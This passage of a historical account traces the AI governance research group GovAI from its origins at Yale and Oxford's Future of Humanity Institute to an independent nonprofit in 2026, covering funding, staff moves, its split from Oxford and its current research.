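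### Other early publications

Flynn had a smaller part in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report that grew out of a 2017 workshop. It covers digital attacks, physical attacks and political manipulation, and proposes further research on how to prevent them. Brundage was the first of its 26 authors, and the University of Oxford lists Flynn fifteenth. His place on the list gives little idea of what he contributed, because the report had so many authors from so many organisations.

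In March 2018 Jeffrey Ding published a report on China's AI strategy and capabilities. Sandberg credits it with correcting several common misconceptions about competition between China and the United States. Flynn gave a talk that year called "AI governance landscape".

Flynn co-wrote *The Windfall Clause* (2020) with Cullen O'Keefe, the lead author, and four others, including Garfinkel, Leung and Dafoe. It proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous compared with the world economy. Signing costs a company little, because it will probably never make that much money. It would be much harder to get the same promise from a company already making such profits, and harder still to make it pay if it changed its mind.

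## From Oxford program to independent centre, 2018 to 2026

The Governance of AI Program kept its first name for only about a year. Dafoe signed the group's annual report for 2018 as director of the "Center for the Governance of AI", which was still part of FHI. He signed alone, although FHI had announced him and Bostrom as co-directors.

The change of name explains much of the disagreement about when the group began. Sandberg counts from the Program's launch in 2017. When the Centre left Oxford in 2021, its staff gave 2018 as the founding year and described the Oxford Program and the Global Politics of AI Research Group at Yale as its predecessors. The EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* page also gives 2018. But in GovAI's *Annual Report 2024*, the staff wrote that they had been doing this work since 2016, and GovAI now says it began at Yale that year, with the Oxford centre following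 in 2018.

Each of these dates marks a different stage of the same group, so none is exactly wrong. The earliest makes GovAI look more established, but the continuity is real, since Garfinkel, who runs GovAI today, was a founding member of the Yale group. The 2016 date would also make Flynn a founder, because he and Dafoe set up the Yale group together, though GovAI names only Dafoe.

### Flynn leaves for Washington

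Flynn left for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) some time between 2018 and 2020. He still gave the Program as his affiliation in 2018, and GovAI listed him as "CSET & GovAI affiliate" in its annual report for 2020.

GovAI's annual report for 2018 offers some evidence for the earlier end of that range. In it, GovAI said it had recently gained the equivalent of one and a half full-time project managers, shared between Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung. Project management had been Flynn's job, so they may have been replacing him. But Dafoe presented the new posts as a way to grow, so the group might have wanted them even if Flynn had stayed.

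At CSET in Washington, Flynn worked on national security, technology law and AI policy. He had advised readers in 2017 to look for positions of influence in that city. Much of his work was about computer chips. He argued that the United States could use narrow export controls to deny the Chinese government tools of repression while leaving most trade alone. In 2020 he also co-wrote *Messier than Oil*, on how to judge which country has an advantage in the data needed for military AI. GovAI listed the paper among its affiliates' work.

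In 2022 Flynn ran for Congress in Oregon's 6th district, largely with money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, and lost the Democratic primary to Andrea Salinas by 26,101 votes to 13,052, according to the EA Forum's page on him. CSET now lists him among its alumni. GovAI still counted him as an affiliate when it relaunched in 2021, but its *Team* page no longer lists him.

### The hiring freeze

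The group did well after Flynn left. By the end of 2020 it had nine core researchers, 21 affiliates and collaborators, and 15 academic publications for the year. Some of this work had quick practical uses. When NeurIPS, the main machine learning conference, began requiring each paper to include a statement of its wider effects on society, GovAI researchers and several colleagues wrote a guide to writing these statements. The guide received more than 14,000 views, compared with about 12,000 abstracts submitted to the conference. Sandberg says the group eventually became FHI's largest team.

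But from 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from hiring or raising money. The hiring ban was especially damaging because a large part of Open Philanthropy's £13.3m grant of 2018 depended on FHI successfully hiring people, so FHI could not get that money either.

Sandberg describes FHI's last years as "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He doesn't give the faculty's reasons for the freeze, so this is one side of the dispute. He does admit that FHI put too little effort into university politics, several times badly misjudged how other parts of the university would take a message, and kept working informally after it had grown too big to do so.

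He adds that senior appointments were nearly impossible to arrange for people whose discipline belonged to another faculty. This must have been awkward for a governance group, which needs political scientists, economists and lawyers more than philosophers.

### Dafoe's offer from DeepMind

By 2021 Dafoe was informally advising Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of DeepMind, and Shane Legg, one of its founders. DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, then offered him a senior job. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he could do more good inside the company, where he would understand the decisions its leaders faced and could advise more of them. He had concluded from history that at critical moments a great deal depends on who is in the room and what ideas they bring. He also thought Hassabis and Legg had the wisdom and concern for safety that he would want in people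 with so much influence, and he didn't mention Oxford's administration among his reasons.

The university told GovAI that Dafoe couldn't hold both jobs, and that GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on his holding both. The staff decided to set up an independent nonprofit. They had considered this before because they expected much less administration and more freedom to try new things. Most people in their network already worked at other universities, companies or think tanks, so GovAI had less to lose by leaving Oxford than a typical research group would.

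The EA Forum page dates the separation to June 2021. At first GovAI had a placeholder website and no board, and was still raising money. GovAI announced its relaunch on 29 October. The original plan was for Dafoe to help lead the nonprofit while working at DeepMind, but by the end of the year Garfinkel was acting director and Dafoe had become president, an advisory position.

One reader of the first announcement saw a severe conflict of interest in the original plan. GovAI studied how governments might regulate AI companies, and regulation could cost Alphabet a lot of money. The staff replied that anyone with a clear conflict would stay out of the relevant decision, for example if GovAI ever ranked companies by how responsible they were. By the relaunch, they had also published a conflict-of-interest policy and said they were not accepting money from private companies.

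This was a reasonable answer, but recusal works best for isolated decisions. It does less to prevent a whole organisation from avoiding certain subjects because one of its leaders works for a company. Moving Dafoe to an advisory role probably helped more. He is now one of GovAI's many affiliates and does not sit on its board.

After leaving the university in 2021, GovAI at first stayed in the same Oxford building as FHI, and Garfinkel was still a research fellow at FHI. The Centre for Effective Altruism acted as GovAI's temporary fiscal sponsor, meaning that an established charity handled the new project's money and legal affairs. In its latest annual report, GovAI (2026) calls 2025 its "first full year as an independent organization", even though it had left the university four years earlier. The most likely explanation is that it remained under a sponsor until some time in 2024. It recently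 completed its first audit, which covered its 2024 accounts.

### Two explanations for the split

Sandberg wrote in 2024 that GovAI left to escape the faculty's bureaucratic restrictions. In 2021 GovAI's staff said that Dafoe's opportunity at DeepMind had prompted the change, and didn't mention the freeze.

These accounts mostly fit together. Dafoe's job explains why the group left when it did, but a research centre that loses its director can often appoint another. The hiring freeze would have made that hard, and the staff had already been thinking about a nonprofit, partly to get away from the paperwork. They might have stayed a year or two longer if Dafoe hadn't received the offer, but the bureaucracy gave them much less reason to look for a way to stay.

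The accounts differ more over who was responsible. Sandberg blames the Philosophy Faculty, while GovAI's staff said the decisive refusal came from the university. "Bureaucracy" may be an unfair word for that refusal, because a university could have good reasons to stop someone from running a research centre while working for a company that the centre studies.

Both sides had a stake in what they wrote. In 2021 several FHI researchers, including Garfinkel, still needed the university's approval to work with the new nonprofit, so it would have been a bad time to complain in public. Sandberg was writing about an institute that Oxford had just closed.

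FHI lasted less than three years after GovAI left. During the freeze it lost lead researchers and most of a promising group of junior researchers, and from 2022 it could not update its website. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

### GovAI in 2026

GovAI ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, about as many as FHI had at its peak. By November 2026 its website listed about 60 people, including visiting researchers. It moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in London in April 2025, and it now also has an office in Washington. Garfinkel is executive director. John Halstead recently became director of research, and Anderljung, who used to run research and policy, is now principal researcher.

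GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as the year before. About 60% went on staff, including the fellows it trains. Open Philanthropy, its largest early funder, had given it nearly $3 million in total by July 2022 and still supports it under the new name Coefficient Giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy also support it.

Training has become a large part of GovAI's work. Each fellow spends three months on a supervised research project, attends seminars and meets people in the field. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, up from 9,700 in 2024. Its annual report lists 74 fellows for 2025 in one place and 81 in another, but either way it accepted fewer than one applicant in 200. About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. This doesn't prove that the fellowship helped them get those jobs, because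 such a selective programme picks people who would probably have had good prospects anyway.

In October 2026 GovAI published its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up*, on the group that had trained from January to April. At least four of those fellows now work at GovAI as research scholars. For summer 2026 GovAI also planned a track for people in operations, communications, management and fundraising, because the field was short of them, much as Flynn had described nine years earlier.

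### From distant dangers to measurements

Garfinkel recalls that when the group started, the most impressive AI systems were "more or less toys" that could play Go and Atari games. Dafoe's 2018 research agenda had to deal largely with systems that nobody had built. GovAI now mostly studies how general-purpose AI is affecting, or could soon affect, security and the economy, and its researchers can often measure some of what they study.

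The centre's researchers and outside colleagues ran a randomised trial of AI tools in legal work and found productivity gains of 34% to 140% on most of the tasks. Amelia Michael compared the cost of a large data centre in the United States and in the United Arab Emirates and found the totals similar. If that is right, American companies that build in the Emirates probably have other reasons, such as subsidies.

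Some of the work is still speculative, but it addresses narrower questions. AI companies test whether their systems could help someone make a biological weapon, and it's hard to know how worried to be about the results. Luca Righetti tried to turn such results into an estimate of risk. He supposed that AI raised the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. The chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic in any year might then rise from 0.15% to 1%.

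Righetti estimated 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. Dividing this by the 0.85-percentage-point increase in probability gives roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so nearly all of the expected harm comes from a rare but extremely deadly event. Six experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the report and reached similar middle estimates, but all were very uncertain. Safeguards could lower the risk considerably.

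These are much closer to the questions that Flynn hoped disentanglement research would produce, but disentanglement probably does not deserve most of the credit. Researchers can run a trial of legal software because the software now exists.

None of GovAI's eight current research areas is specifically about two of the older questions, what Dafoe called ideal governance and whether AI could make tyranny permanent, although one area leaves room for speculative ideas. The list still includes competition between the United States and China, and military uses of AI. For 2026, GovAI also planned to study the effects of AI that automates AI research, a topic close to Dafoe's original concerns.

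GovAI's dealings with governments have changed the most since 2018, when Leung could see no concrete policy recommendations for the near term. It now has specific things to tell officials. Anderljung was a vice-chair in drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can meet their legal obligations. Other staff have studied how the US Department of Labor could measure AI's effects on jobs, and have commented on AI companies' safety rules. GovAI reports all this itself, partly to donors, and being consulted does not mean it changed a decision.

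### Where the early team went

Several members of the early team are now the kind of influential people the Program hoped to advise. Dafoe is senior director of frontier strategy and governance at Google DeepMind. Leung, who previously worked at OpenAI, is now the prime minister's adviser on AI and chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI.

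Others stayed in research. Baobao Zhang is an associate professor of political science at Syracuse University. Jeffrey Ding, who wrote the 2018 report on China, is an assistant professor at George Washington University and sits on GovAI's board. Roxanne Heston had joined Flynn's new employer, CSET, by 2020. GovAI doesn't list her, Tanya Singh or Laura Pomarius among its current staff and affiliates.
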